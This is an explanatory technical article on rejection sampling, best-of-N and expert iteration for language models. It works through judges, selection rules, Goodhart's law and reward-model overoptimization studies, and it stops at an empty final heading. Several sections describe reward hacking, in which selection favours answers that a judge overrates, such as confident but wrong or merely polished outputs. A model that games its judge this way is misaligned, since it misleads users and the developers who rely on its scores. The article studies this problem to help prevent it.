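# Rejection sampling, best-of-N and expert iteration: what is measured when model samples are kept because a judge accepts them

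## How sampling, judging and keeping works

A language model can give different answers to the same prompt each time it is run. Developers sample a batch of answers, score them with a judge, and keep only the ones that score well. They then give the kept answers to users or use them to train the next version of the model. This practice has several names, chiefly rejection sampling, best-of-N and expert iteration.

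The model that produces the answers is the generator, and each answer is a candidate until selection ends. The candidates kept are the ones a judge accepted. Whether they are also good depends on what the judge checks, the rule that turns its verdicts into decisions to keep or discard, and which candidates the generator produced.

### Drawing different answers from one model

A language model generates text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the text so far. The software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again. The probability of a whole answer y to a prompt x is therefore the product of its token probabilities: p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | x, y₁) · p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂), and so on to the last token. Two runs on the same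 prompt may differ at the third word, and because each then continues from different text, a small difference in wording can lead to a different method and a different result.

A setting called temperature controls how much the runs vary. The software divides the model's raw token scores by it before converting them to probabilities. At a low temperature, the model nearly always picks the most likely token. At zero, it gives essentially the same answer every time, so a judge has nothing to choose from. Common settings for this purpose are temperatures between 0.7 and 1.0, with 10 to 30 or more candidates per prompt, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a textbook on training models after their initial training on text.

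### From verdicts to a selection

A judge takes a prompt and one or two candidates and returns a verdict, which may be a yes or no, a number, or a preference between two candidates. A selection rule then determines which candidates to keep based on the verdicts. The rule includes the cut-off, the treatment of ties, and any limit on how many candidates one prompt may contribute.

A threshold rule keeps every candidate that passes, regardless of how the others score, so a prompt can contribute anywhere from none to all of its candidates. A top-score rule keeps the highest-scoring candidate for each prompt, even when every candidate is bad, and nothing in the output shows that the one it kept was bad.

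The selection rule also affects which prompts end up in the training data. Lambert gives an example with five prompts and four candidates for each. Taking the best candidate per prompt keeps one for every prompt, including one that scored only 0.6. Taking the five highest scores overall keeps two candidates for the third prompt and none for the fifth, which in this example is equivalent to a threshold of 0.7.

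### What different judges check

The strictest judge is a proof checker such as Lean, a programming language in which mathematicians and models write proofs as code. It checks every inference and rejects any proof with a gap. It cannot check whether the formal statement expresses the intended question, and it needs a formal statement, which most questions put to a language model do not have.

An answer match checks whether the candidate's final answer is the same as a stored correct one. It does not check the working that led to the answer. A test suite runs a candidate program on a list of inputs and compares the outputs with the expected ones. A pass covers only those inputs, so a program that crashes on an empty list can pass if no test includes one.

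Proof checkers, answer matches and test suites are verifiers, meaning judges that decide whether a candidate is correct. In their statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, which shares its main title with Lambert's book, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) caution that such checks usually capture a narrow notion of quality and leave out helpfulness, safety and tone.

Developers often use a reward model as the judge. This is a neural network trained on human comparisons to give each answer a score. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) describes several reward models for summaries of Reddit posts. Labelers read two summaries of the same post and picked the better one. Training then adjusted the network so that the probability of a labeler preferring summary A to summary B was σ(r_A − r_B), where r is a summary's score and σ(z) = 1/(1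 + e^(−z)). A summary that scores one point higher than another is therefore preferred about 73% of the time.

That formula uses only the difference between two scores. Adding the same constant to the scores of all the answers to a prompt wouldn't change how well they fit the comparisons, so the zero point is a convention. Stiennon and colleagues set it so that the human-written reference summaries averaged zero. A reward score is therefore more reliable for ranking answers to one prompt than for comparing answers across prompts or applying a fixed cut-off.

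Reward models also learn biases from their training data. Stiennon and colleagues added "What should I do?" to the end of reference summaries of posts from a forum where people tell embarrassing stories rather than ask for advice. The smaller of two reward models scored the unaltered summary higher only 34.3% of the time, compared with 74.5% for the larger one.

The least constrained judge on the list is a general-purpose language model instructed to grade. Sometimes its prompt includes the correct answer. Without that answer it is called a reference-free judge, and its verdict on a hard problem is only as good as its ability to solve the problem. It costs little to run and works on almost any task, but its individual verdicts aren't based on a calculation or a fixed record of human choices. Liu and colleagues list bias and overconfidence among its risks.

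People can also be judges, and the other kinds of judge often stand in for them. People do not apply one fixed standard either. In the summary project, the researchers agreed with each other on about 73% of comparisons.

The number any judge returns is a proxy score. The property the developers wanted to measure, such as correctness or usefulness to a reader, is the true quality. Liu and colleagues write the true quality as the learned score plus an error term, and point out that the error on the selected answers matters more than its average size. A candidate can score highest because it is good or because the judge overrates it, and selecting by score alone favors both kinds of candidate.

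### The three procedures

Best-of-N draws N candidates for a prompt, scores them, and returns the one with the highest score. It doesn't train the model, so all the computation it needs happens when the prompt is answered. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) applied it to a version of GPT-3 that answers questions with the help of a web browser, with a reward model as judge and N set to 4, 16 or 64. Human raters preferred the largest model's best-of-64 answers to the same model's single answers 68% of the time.

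In rejection-sampling fine-tuning, developers draw candidates for a large set of prompts, keep those that the selection rule accepts, and fine-tune the model on them. This raises the probability of each token in the kept text. The rejected candidates have no direct effect, because the training data doesn't show what was wrong with them. Lambert calls the method one of the most widely used and least documented in its field, with no canonical implementation.

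Expert iteration repeats the process, with the improved model as the next generator:

```
generator = starting model
repeat
    kept = empty list
    for each training prompt x
        draw N candidates for x from generator
        score each candidate with the judge
        add to kept every pair (x, candidate) that the selection rule accepts
    generator = starting model, fine-tuned on kept
until results on separate test questions stop improving
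```

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning is one pass through the outer loop. Best-of-N draws and scores samples for a single prompt and keeps the one with the highest score, without training.

The line that fine-tunes the starting model, rather than the latest one, follows *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which did this to avoid overfitting. Other versions continue from the latest model. In STaR, the generator wrote out its reasoning and an answer for each training question, and the loop kept the samples whose answers matched the correct one. Questions the generator never gets right add no training data, so progress stops once it solves no new ones. To address this, STaR showed the model the correct answer as a hint, asked for reasoning that leads to it, and deleted the hint before training. The hints raised accuracy from 68.8% to 72.5% on multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge.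 They added little on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, where the final training data covered only 28.7% of the questions.

Expert iteration began in game playing. Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, paired a neural network for the board game Hex with a tree search, a program that looks ahead through possible moves. The search (the "expert") used the network's suggestions to find stronger moves than the network found alone. The network (the "apprentice") learned to imitate those moves, and the improved network then guided a better search. AlphaZero, which reached superhuman play in chess, Go and shogi, combines search and learning in a similar way, as *Policy Gradient Search* (2019) explains. In language model research, Stiennon and colleagues used best-of-N with up to 2,048 candidates to test their reward models, since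 optimizing against a good judge should produce good summaries. A year later Nakano and colleagues made best-of-N part of their best system, after finding that it improved answers more than reinforcement learning against the same reward model. Zelikman and colleagues then adapted the loop from game playing, replacing the search with an answer match. Developers have since used sampling and filtering in large training pipelines, including that of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1.

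### Rejection sampling in the original sense

In statistics, rejection sampling lets someone draw random values from a target distribution p when they can only draw from a simpler distribution q. They find a constant M such that p(y) is never larger than M·q(y). They draw a value y from q, accept it with probability p(y) / (M·q(y)), and otherwise throw it away and draw again. The accepted values follow p exactly, and each one takes M draws on average. The method only works if the ratio of p to q can be computed for any y, at least up to a constant factor.

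Rejection sampling for language models borrows the outline of the statistical method. In Lambert's account, the current model is q, high-quality answers are the target, and a reward model is the filter. But nobody can write down a probability distribution over high-quality answers, so there is no ratio to compute, and the method uses the judge's verdict instead of a calculated probability. Some papers use the term even more loosely. Nakano and colleagues use it for best-of-N, which involves no training, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) treats "rejection sampling", "best-of-N" and "reranking" as synonyms. Lambert reserves the name for the version that ends in fine-tuning.

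The old meaning of rejection sampling holds exactly in one case, that of a fixed yes-or-no judge with a threshold rule. Each candidate's acceptance probability is then either one or zero, and the kept candidates are a true random sample from the generator's own distribution, restricted to answers that the judge accepts. This restriction selects for correct answers only as far as the judge's verdicts match correctness. The top-score rule does not fit this description and needs different formulas, because whether a candidate is kept depends on which others were drawn with it.

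### One question, eight candidates

A generator is asked, "A pack of four pens costs 1.50 dollars. How much do twelve pens cost?" The correct answer is 4.50 dollars. The table shows eight candidates in the order the generator might produce them. The candidates and reward scores are invented for illustration.

| Candidate | Working and wording | Final answer | Answer match | Reward score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
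| 1 | 12 ÷ 4 = 3 packs; 3 × 1.50 = 4.50 | 4.50 | accept | 1.2 |
| 2 | 1.50 ÷ 4 = 0.375 a pen; 12 × 0.375 = 4.50 | 4.50 | accept | 0.9 |
| 3 | 12 ÷ 4 = 3; 3 + 1.50 = 4.50 | 4.50 | accept | 0.7 |
| 4 | As candidate 1, but opens with "I think" and ends with "though I may have misread the question" | 4.50 | accept | 0.3 |
| 5 | As candidate 1, with the result in words | four dollars fifty | reject | 0.8 |
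| 6 | "Each pen costs 0.38, so the total is exactly 4.56. I have double-checked this." | 4.56 | reject | 1.6 |
| 7 | 12 × 1.50 = 18.00 | 18.00 | reject | −0.9 |
| 8 | 12 ÷ 1.50 = 8.00 | 8.00 | reject | −1.1 |

Candidate 3 adds the price to the number of packs instead of multiplying, but the error doesn't change the result because 3 + 1.50 and 3 × 1.50 both equal 4.50. Candidate 6 rounds the price of a pen too early, and is the only candidate that includes an assurance. Candidate 5 is right, but this answer match rejects it because its answer isn't written in digits.

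Five of the eight final answers are correct. A common measure of what a generator can reach is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. With c correct answers among n draws, the usual estimate is 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Here the estimate is 62.5% for k = 1, about 89% for k = 2, and 100% for k = 4 or more, since only three candidates are wrong. Pass@k assumes that a correct answer will be recognized whenever one is sampled, so it is an upper bound on best-of-N accuracy rather than a prediction of it.

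Best-of-8 with the reward model falls short of that ceiling because it returns candidate 6, which is wrong. If the generator had stopped after five candidates, the same judge would have returned candidate 1, so in this instance drawing three more made the result worse. An answer match would have ruled out candidate 6, but it requires knowing the correct answer in advance, which isn't possible when a user asks something new. Four candidates would also pass the answer match, so a tie-break would have to choose between them. A tie-break that prefers the shortest text could well pick candidate 3.

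In rejection-sampling fine-tuning, the correct answer is usually known. With the answer match and a threshold rule, candidates 1 to 4 go into the training data. The precision of the selection, meaning the share of accepted candidates that are good, is four out of four if "good" means a correct final answer and three out of four if it means sound reasoning. Candidate 3 counts as much in training as candidate 1. With the reward model and a top-score rule, candidate 6 would be the only training example from this question.

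Cases like candidate 3 occur in practice. Zelikman and colleagues found that sampling at higher temperatures made correct answers with incorrect reasoning substantially more likely. When they trained on such samples in an arithmetic task, the model's written working gradually became meaningless and the model stopped improving. Such correct answers are more likely on multiple-choice questions, because a guess among five options is right about 20% of the time. The researchers left how to filter out bad reasoning in these settings as an open problem.

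In expert iteration, the fine-tuned model produces the next batch, and it is somewhat more likely than before to add where it should multiply. Suppose a question in the second round is about twenty pens. Adding gives 5 + 1.50 = 6.50, but the correct answer is 7.50, so the answer match rejects the candidate. Over many rounds and varied questions, a verifier can weed out a method that worked by coincidence, as long as the coincidence is rare in the training set. If the reward model keeps scoring assurances highly, it will not weed them out. A generator trained on candidate 6 would produce more candidates like it in the second round, and still more in the third.

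## What the mathematics of selection predicts

The number of overrated answers that survive selection depends on the selection rule, the judge's error rates and the mix of candidates. In simple cases, a few lines of algebra are enough to calculate it.

### Keeping everything that passes

For a threshold rule with a fixed yes-or-no judge, let w be the pass rate, the probability that one sample from the generator passes. Selection raises the probability of every accepted answer from p(y | x) to p(y | x) / w and lowers that of every other answer to zero. The probabilities of all accepted answers rise by the same factor, so their ratios don't change. If the generator writes one accepted solution three times as often as another, the kept data will have the same three-to-one ratio on average.

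KL divergence measures how far the selected distribution lies from the generator's own. It is the average, over selected answers, of the natural logarithm of each answer's probability after selection divided by its probability before. A threshold rule with pass rate w multiplies the probability of every accepted answer by 1/w, so the KL divergence is −log w. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) prove this in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*. The divergence is 0.69 nats at a pass rate of 50% and 3.91 nats at 2%. Getting one accepted answer takes 1/w draws on average.

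KL divergence gives the distance but not the direction. To find out whether the kept answers are good, we need Bayes' rule. Let g be the share of the generator's candidates that are good, t the share of good candidates that the judge accepts, and f the share of bad candidates that it accepts. Then

precision = g·t / (g·t + (1 − g)·f)

A judge with fixed error rates can have high precision on one prompt and low precision on another, because precision also depends on the share of candidates that are good. Suppose a judge accepts 95% of good candidates and 10% of bad ones. If half of 1,000 candidates are good, it accepts 475 good ones and 50 bad ones, a precision of about 0.90. If only 2% are good, as on a harder prompt, it accepts 19 of the 20 good candidates and 98 of the 980 bad ones, and precision falls to 0.16. To reach a precision of 0.90 on the harder prompt, the judge would have to accept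 no more than about 0.2% of bad candidates.

The KL divergence is 0.64 nats on the first prompt and 2.15 nats on the second, harder prompt. Selection therefore changed the distribution more on the harder prompt, and most of the samples it kept there are wrong. Drawing more candidates doesn't raise the share of accepted samples that are correct, because correct and incorrect acceptances grow in proportion.

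Whether repeating the loop helps depends on the kind of errors the judge makes. Suppose fine-tuning reproduces the kept distribution exactly, so that 16% of the second round's candidates are good. If the judge's errors are fixed, meaning it always gives the same verdict on the same answer, every candidate in the second round passes and precision stays at 0.16. If its errors are random and independent each time, the second round again multiplies the odds of a good answer by t/f = 9.5. Precision rises to 0.65, and a third round raises it to 0.95. Errors caused by a missing test case or a bias toward confident wording are nearly fixed. Varying the questions, as with the ones about twelve and twenty pens, can make a fixed error behave more like a random one.

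### Keeping the highest score

The simplest formula for best-of-N gives the judge's own win rate, which is how often the judge scores the best-of-N answer above a single fresh sample from the same generator. The comparison involves N + 1 samples, N for best-of-N and one for its opponent. If there are no ties, each sample is equally likely to have the highest score, so best-of-N wins with probability N/(N + 1). This holds for any judge, even one that scores at random, so a high win rate by the same judge that did the selecting is not evidence of quality.

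For the KL divergence, replace each score with its percentile u among the generator's answers, so that a single sample is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The highest of N samples lies below u with probability u^N, and its density at u is N·u^(N−1). That density is also the ratio of the probability after selection to the probability before. Averaging its logarithm over the selected answers gives log N + (N − 1)·E[log u]. The average of log u for the winner is −1/N, so

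KL = log N − (N − 1)/N

| N | Judge's own win rate | KL divergence (nats) | Winner's expected score, if scores are normal (standard deviations above the mean) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.800 | 0.64 | 1.03 |
| 16 | 0.941 | 1.84 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 0.999 | 5.91 | 3.24 |

The density never exceeds N, so best-of-N can make an answer at most N times as likely as it was. With 16 samples, an answer that the generator gives once in a million tries stays very rare, however highly the judge scores it.

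Beirami and colleagues proved that the KL formula, which many papers had used as an exact equation, is only an upper bound. They gave the example of a model with two equally likely answers, one of which scores higher. Best-of-N returns the better answer with probability 1 − 1/2^N. The KL divergence cannot exceed log 2, about 0.69 nats, however large N becomes, while the formula grows without limit. The win rate cannot exceed 0.75, because the better answer is compared with itself half the time, which is a tie. The formula is accurate when repeated answers are unlikely, roughly when N² times the probability of the most likely answer is well below 1. It overstates the divergence when N times the probability of the top-scoring answer is well above 1. For a prompt such as "What is the capital of France?", the researchers found the formula loose even at about 20 samples. It is more accurate for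 long essays, which rarely repeat word for word.

At the same KL divergence, best-of-N has a higher win rate than a threshold rule but needs more samples. If a fraction w of answers pass the threshold, returning the first one that passes gives a win rate of 1 − w/2 by the judge's own scores. Setting w to 0.16 gives about the same KL divergence as best-of-16, 1.84 nats. The win rate is then 0.92, slightly below the 0.94 of best-of-16, but the threshold rule needs only about six draws on average instead of sixteen.

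### How style gets selected

Suppose a judge's score is the sum of quality and style, where style is everything else the judge rewards, such as length, formatting or assurances. Across the candidates for one prompt, let quality and style be independent normal variables with mean zero and variances V_Q and V_S. The score then has variance V_Q + V_S, and the highest-scoring of N candidates has an expected score of m_N·√(V_Q + V_S), where m_N is the expected maximum of N standard normal draws (1.77 for N = 16).

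For independent normal variables, a high score divides between its parts in proportion to their variances. The winner's expected gains over an average candidate are therefore

quality gain = m_N · V_Q / √(V_Q + V_S)

style gain = m_N · V_S / √(V_Q + V_S)

The table keeps the variance of style at 0.5 and lets the candidates become more alike in quality.

| Variance of quality | Quality gain, N = 16 | Style gain, N = 16 | How often the judge prefers the better of two candidates |
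|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.44 | 0.72 | 80% |
| 0.1 | 0.23 | 1.14 | 63% |
| 0 | 0 | 1.25 | no better one exists |

In the first row, the rule mostly selects for quality. In the second, with the same judge, style contributes five times as much to the winner's advantage as quality does. The rule selects more for style as the candidates get closer in quality. A perfect judge would have gained 0.56 in quality in the second row, so this judge achieves about two fifths of the possible gain.

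The last column implies that a judge can be more accurate in testing than in use. A developer who tests this judge on answers of widely varying quality will find that it picks the better one 80% of the time, but its accuracy may be closer to 63% on sixteen samples from one model answering the same prompt. Filtering the samples first can lower accuracy further. If an answer match removes all the wrong answers, it also removes much of the variation in quality before a reward model chooses among the right ones.

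*Learning Better Reasoning for Generative Recommendation with Semantic IDs* (2026) found a related empirical pattern in recommendation systems. The candidates were pieces of reasoning, each scored by how much it helped the model predict a user's next item. Best-of-N tended to help less on datasets where the candidates for one user differed little in score. Some of the differences were small because the user's history already made the next item easy to predict, so reasoning could add little.

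The style example is a case of Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." In the law's regressional form, a score is quality plus independent noise. The highest-scoring candidate probably had some luck, so its quality tends to fall short of its score. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun et al., 2025) compares this with the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item. In the table's first row, the winner's score is 2.16 but its expected quality is only 1.44.

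If the errors are independent and normal, expected quality still rises with N, but more slowly than the score. If a developer sees true quality fall as N grows, something other than this form of the law must be the cause.

### When more selection lowers quality

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a general version of the reassuring result, in which the expected quality of accepted samples rises without limit as the score cut-off rises. The proof assumes that quality has a finite average and no upper limit, and that the error is independent of quality and has a light tail. A light tail here means that, among errors above a given size, the share exceeding that size by more than one unit falls toward zero as the size grows.

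Heavy-tailed errors, where very large values are uncommon but not vanishingly rare, can reverse the conclusion. An extreme score is then more likely to come from a very large error than from high quality. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which increasing the measure further doesn't help the true goal, from a strong form, in which it harms the goal. They prove that the tail of the error distribution determines which form applies.

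Over the range of N that developers use, a rare bug in the judge has much the same effect as a heavy tail. Suppose the judge in the first row of the style table gives a score of 10 to one candidate in a thousand, always of average quality. With 16 samples, such a candidate appears 1.6% of the time and the quality gain falls only from 1.44 to 1.42, so a check at N = 16 would reveal almost nothing wrong. The gain peaks at about 1.86 somewhere between 100 and 200 samples. At 1,000 samples, the bug appears 63% of the time and the gain is down to 0.97. Kwa and colleagues note that ordinary sampling is inefficient at reaching the extreme tail, so they also searched directly for token sequences that score highly.

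The outcome is worse if the overrated candidates are bad. If the same one-in-a-thousand candidates have a quality of −3, the expected gain at 1,000 samples is −0.92, so a single random answer would be better. The error now depends on quality, so the theorem above no longer applies.

Selection can lower quality even without heavy tails if quality and style are negatively correlated. In the second row of the style table, quality has a variance of 0.1 and style a variance of 0.5. Suppose all variables are still normal, but weaker candidates tend to be more polished, with a correlation of −0.6 between quality and style. The winner of 16 candidates then scores 1.02 above average, but its quality is 0.10 below average. With these variances, quality falls whenever the correlation is below about −0.45. With the first row's variances, it could not fall at any correlation, because quality varies more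 than style.

*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) extends the theory to errors that depend on the goal. In one class of cases, a lighter tail on the error makes the true goal fall faster for the same cut-off, the opposite of what the theory suggests when the error is independent of the goal. A developer therefore can't tell from the shape of a reward model's score distribution alone whether the model is safe to optimize, because it also matters which answers receive the errors.

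### Training on what passed

Fine-tuning on accepted samples looks like ordinary imitation of good examples. It is also a form of reinforcement learning, and the proof is short. Let R(y) be 1 if the judge accepts answer y and 0 if it does not, and let θ stand for the generator's parameters. The pass rate is

w(θ) = Σ p_θ(y | x) · R(y)

summed over all possible answers. To raise it, a training algorithm follows its gradient, the direction of change in θ that increases w fastest. Since the gradient of log p equals the gradient of p divided by p,

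∇w = Σ R(y) · ∇p_θ(y | x) = Σ p_θ(y | x) · R(y) · ∇log p_θ(y | x)

The last expression is an average over the generator's own answers. A developer can estimate it by drawing N candidates and averaging R(y)·∇log p_θ(y | x). Rejected candidates have R = 0 and contribute nothing. For accepted candidates, ∇log p_θ(y | x) is the direction in which fine-tuning on the text y moves the parameters. So one small fine-tuning step on the accepted samples, with their summed gradient divided by N, is one policy gradient step with a reward of 0 or 1.

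Zelikman and colleagues pointed out this connection for STaR and noted two reasons their method only approximates it. They used the model's most likely output instead of random samples, and they took several gradient steps on the same batch, so after the first step the model was no longer the one that had produced the samples. If the model were trained until it matched the kept data perfectly, its distribution would be the generator's original distribution restricted to accepted answers, which is also what the threshold rule produces.

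The reward in this derivation is the judge's verdict, so training raises the acceptance rate, which is g·t + (1 − g)·f in the notation used for precision. The rate rises when the model gives more good answers and also when it gives more bad answers of the kind the judge misses, and the gradient has no term that separates the two. On the hard prompt above, the pass rate was 11.7%, of which 9.8 percentage points came from bad answers.

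STaR ran into a limit on questions its generator never got right, and even a perfect judge does not remove that limit. Davis and Recht (2025) stress in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* that no refinement of the policy gradient removes it either.

### Which prompts fill the training data

Most training sets contain both easy and hard prompts. If an easy prompt has a pass rate of 0.9, a hard one has a pass rate of 0.05, and the developer draws 16 candidates for each, then on average 14.4 candidates pass for the easy prompt and 0.8 for the hard one. If the developer keeps every candidate that passes, about 95% of the data comes from the prompt that the model could already answer. There is a 44% chance that the hard prompt contributes nothing.

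A developer can instead average over the accepted samples for each prompt, so that every prompt with at least one success has the same total weight. The hard prompt's expected share then rises from 5% to 36%. It stays below half because some of the hard prompt's batches contain no success.

This change alters what the training maximizes. Keeping every passing sample maximizes the average pass rate across prompts. Averaging over each prompt's passing samples maximizes something close to the average logarithm of the pass rate, as Davis and Recht show. If w is the pass rate, the gradient of log w is ∇w / w, so a prompt with a pass rate of 0.05 has a weight of 20 and one with 0.9 a weight of 1.1. With a finite number of samples N, the weight is (1 − (1 − w)^N) / w, or about 11 for the hard prompt when N = 16. To maximize the logarithm exactly, the developer would have to sample each prompt until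 a set number of answers pass, which takes an average of 20 draws per accepted answer on the hard prompt. *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL* (2025) also discusses how many samples hard prompts need, and criticizes the usual sampling procedure as too coarse.

Tajwar and colleagues connect the weights to pass@k in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They prove that dividing by the number of successes follows the gradient of pass@1 plus half that of pass@2, a third that of pass@3, and so on up to pass@N. Drawing more samples therefore not only reduces noise but also changes the objective, giving more weight to prompts where success is rare. A method built on this idea outperformed standard reinforcement learning in every setting they tested. On mathematical reasoning, it needed up to 20 times less sampling at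 test time than GRPO, a widely used algorithm that divides by the standard deviation of the rewards.

It is less clear whether the logarithm is the right target. Tajwar and colleagues call it the principled choice because, like ordinary supervised training, it treats a correct answer as data to which the model should assign high probability. Davis and Recht object that this interpretation works only if each question has a single correct answer, and they see no reason to prefer any transformation over the plain pass rate. They add that all the transformations would lead to the same result for a model flexible enough to solve every question. The two positions are partly compatible. Tajwar and colleagues count only the final answer as the output and treat the reasoning before it as a hidden step, which gives a mathematics question one correct answer. Their interpretation is harder to apply to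 a programming task with many valid solutions. For models that can't solve everything, the experimental results support giving hard prompts more weight.

With an imperfect judge, that extra weight lowers the precision of the training set, because precision is lowest on hard prompts. For the two prompts in the Bayes calculation, one with half its candidates good and the other with 2%, keeping every passing sample gives a combined training set with a precision of 0.77. Weighting the prompts equally reduces it to 0.53. Upweighting rare successes is sensible with a proof checker but risky with a reference-free judge, because the samples such a judge accepts on hard problems are often wrong.

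### Is best-of-N the best use of the samples?

Returning the top-scoring candidate may not be the best policy, even when the judge is known and the number of samples is fixed. Three recent analyses reach different conclusions about this policy, mostly because their assumptions differ: *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025), the work by Khalaf and colleagues on the winner's curse, and *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026).

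| Analysis | Measure of success | Main assumption | Verdict on best-of-N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Expected true reward | The judge's squared error is small on average over the generator's answers | Suboptimal in general, even with the best N |
| Khalaf and colleagues | Expected true reward as N grows | No tied scores; true reward is bounded | At most one turning point |
| Sriraman and Block | Win rate by true reward | The judge rarely misorders two of the generator's answers | Optimal up to a logarithmic factor, with the best N |

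Huang and colleagues compare best-of-N with a better model whose answers the generator could in principle produce. They show that, leaving out constants and logarithms, best-of-N falls short of that model by at most C/N + ε√N. Here ε is the square root of the judge's mean squared error, and C is the coverage coefficient, which measures how much more often the better model gives its own typical answers than the generator does. The first term falls as N grows because a larger batch is more likely to contain a good answer, and the second rises because a larger batch is also more likely to contain an answer that the judge badly overrates.

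The second term arises because a judge's errors can be negligible on average and still determine most of the selections. Suppose the judge is accurate except on a set of answers that make up a fraction 1/N of the generator's output, which it overrates by ε√N. The mean squared error is only ε², but best-of-N draws at least one of the overrated answers about 63% of the time, and when it does, it returns one if the other candidates are similar to each other.

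With C = 10 and ε = 0.01, the two terms add up to about 1.03 at N = 10, 0.19 at N = 160 and 0.33 at N = 1,000. These figures are only orders of magnitude because the constants are missing. At the best N, the shortfall shrinks in proportion to ε^(2/3), while the shortfall of the best possible method shrinks in proportion to ε. For ε = 0.001, these rates give 0.01 and 0.001. Best-of-N achieves the faster rate if no single answer is much more likely under the better model than under the generator. Huang and colleagues think this stricter assumption is usually unrealistic for language models.

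"Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?" traces the problem to a tradeoff in choosing N, since a large N helps find good answers but a small N protects against the judge's errors. It proposes InferenceTimePessimism, which uses a separate setting to control how cautious the method is. The method computes a cut-off from one batch of samples, then accepts a candidate from a second batch with a probability proportional to how far its score exceeds the cut-off. Its performance guarantee doesn't weaken as N grows. On GSM8K with an imperfect reward model, best-of-N's accuracy rose and then fell as N increased, while InferenceTimePessimism avoided the fall.

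Khalaf and colleagues study when such a fall must happen. They convert the judge's scores to percentiles and treat true reward as a function of the percentile. As N grows, expected true reward either moves in one direction throughout or changes direction exactly once, depending on the slope of true reward at the two ends of the percentile scale. If true reward rises with the score at the bottom and falls at the top, best-of-N first improves answers and later makes them worse. If it rises at both ends, more samples always help.

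For illustration, suppose a candidate whose score is at percentile u, on a scale from 0 to 1, has true reward u − 0.5·u^20. True reward then rises with the score over the bottom 89% of candidates and falls over the rest, so the highest-scoring candidate is no better than the median one. The expected true reward is 0.48 for a single random answer, 0.75 for best-of-8, 0.72 for best-of-16 and 0.51 for best-of-1,000.

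The theorem of Khalaf and colleagues predicts reward hacking only under certain conditions, although they call it inevitable. It also allows steady improvement, steady decline, or an early fall followed by a recovery. One condition concerns the highest scores the judge can give. A batch of 16 may almost never contain such scores, so the turning point can lie beyond any practical N. The theorem also assumes that scores never tie, which excludes a plain pass-or-fail verifier.

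Sriraman and Block measure the judge by how often it misorders two typical answers, rather than by squared error, because doubling all of a judge's scores changes its squared error but not which candidate best-of-N returns. They measure the result by its win rate against a single answer from the generator, rather than by true reward, because for an essay or a conversation people observe only preferences between answers, not a numerical reward. By win rate, best-of-N with a well-chosen N is as good as any method can be, up to a logarithmic factor, while InferenceTimePessimism can do much worse.

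The conclusion changes because a win rate ignores the size of a loss. The examples where best-of-N does badly in the earlier analysis depend on a small set of answers with very different true rewards. Under a win rate, a disastrous answer and a slightly worse one both count as one loss. That is reasonable for choosing between drafts of a poem, but expected reward is the better measure for medical advice, where one terrible answer can outweigh many small improvements, so the more pessimistic result is the relevant one there.

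Too large an N still does harm when quality is measured by win rate, because the bound includes the judge's misordering rate multiplied by N. To limit this, Sriraman and Block choose at random among the top 1/M of the candidates, keeping M fixed as N grows. With M = 16 and N = 1,000, the method picks one of the top 63 candidates. Its KL divergence is about 2.8 nats, compared with 5.9 for best-of-N, and its win rate according to the judge is still about 0.97. As N grows, the method approaches a threshold rule that accepts samples in the top sixteenth of the generator's scores.

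The dispute largely disappears when answers are only right or wrong, because expected reward and win rate then measure the same thing up to a constant factor. A well-tuned best-of-N is optimal under both analyses. Sriraman and Block also observe that in Huang and colleagues' experiments, best-of-N with the best N mostly matched or beat the more complicated method.

The favorable results all depend on choosing N well, and the judge's scores alone can't guide that choice because they rise with N even when true quality falls. Khalaf and colleagues offer a procedure for finding the N beyond which true quality declines, using a set of answers scored by both the judge and a measure of true quality. Gao and colleagues located such turning points experimentally, using a large reward model as a stand-in for true quality. Huang and colleagues warn that the best N for an individual prompt may be impossible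 to know. To tune N at all, a developer needs true scores for at least a sample of answers.

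## Experiments with a simulated judge and a known true score

True scores are expensive to collect from people. Measuring how answer quality changes up to best-of-1,000 takes a great many comparisons, because the differences are small and each point on the curve needs its own. Gao and colleagues avoided this expense by treating a large reward model's scores as the true scores. They trained smaller reward models on its labels, used a small one to select among the candidates, and scored the selected answers with the large one. This gave them a proxy score and a "true" score for every answer.

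### A reward model in place of people

The large "gold" model has 6 billion parameters, and OpenAI had trained it on human comparisons for InstructGPT, an early model for following instructions. The main generator was a 1.2-billion-parameter version of GPT-3. Gao and colleagues sampled pairs of answers to the same prompt, and the gold model labeled the higher-scoring answer as preferred. They collected 100,000 such comparisons, held back 10% for testing, and trained proxy models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. The labels contained no randomness, so a proxy's errors came from its own limits and those of its training data.

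The researchers shifted all scores so that the generator's average answer scored zero, and measured gold scores in standard deviations. One of their prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With a proxy of 12 million parameters, best-of-10 returned "A sponge" (proxy score 0.23, gold score 0.48), while best-of-100 returned an answer about a tornado (proxy score 0.90, gold score −0.34). Scores for a single question are erratic, but averages over many prompts change smoothly with N. As N grows, the average gold score rises and then falls, while the average proxy score keeps rising.

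### The overoptimization curve

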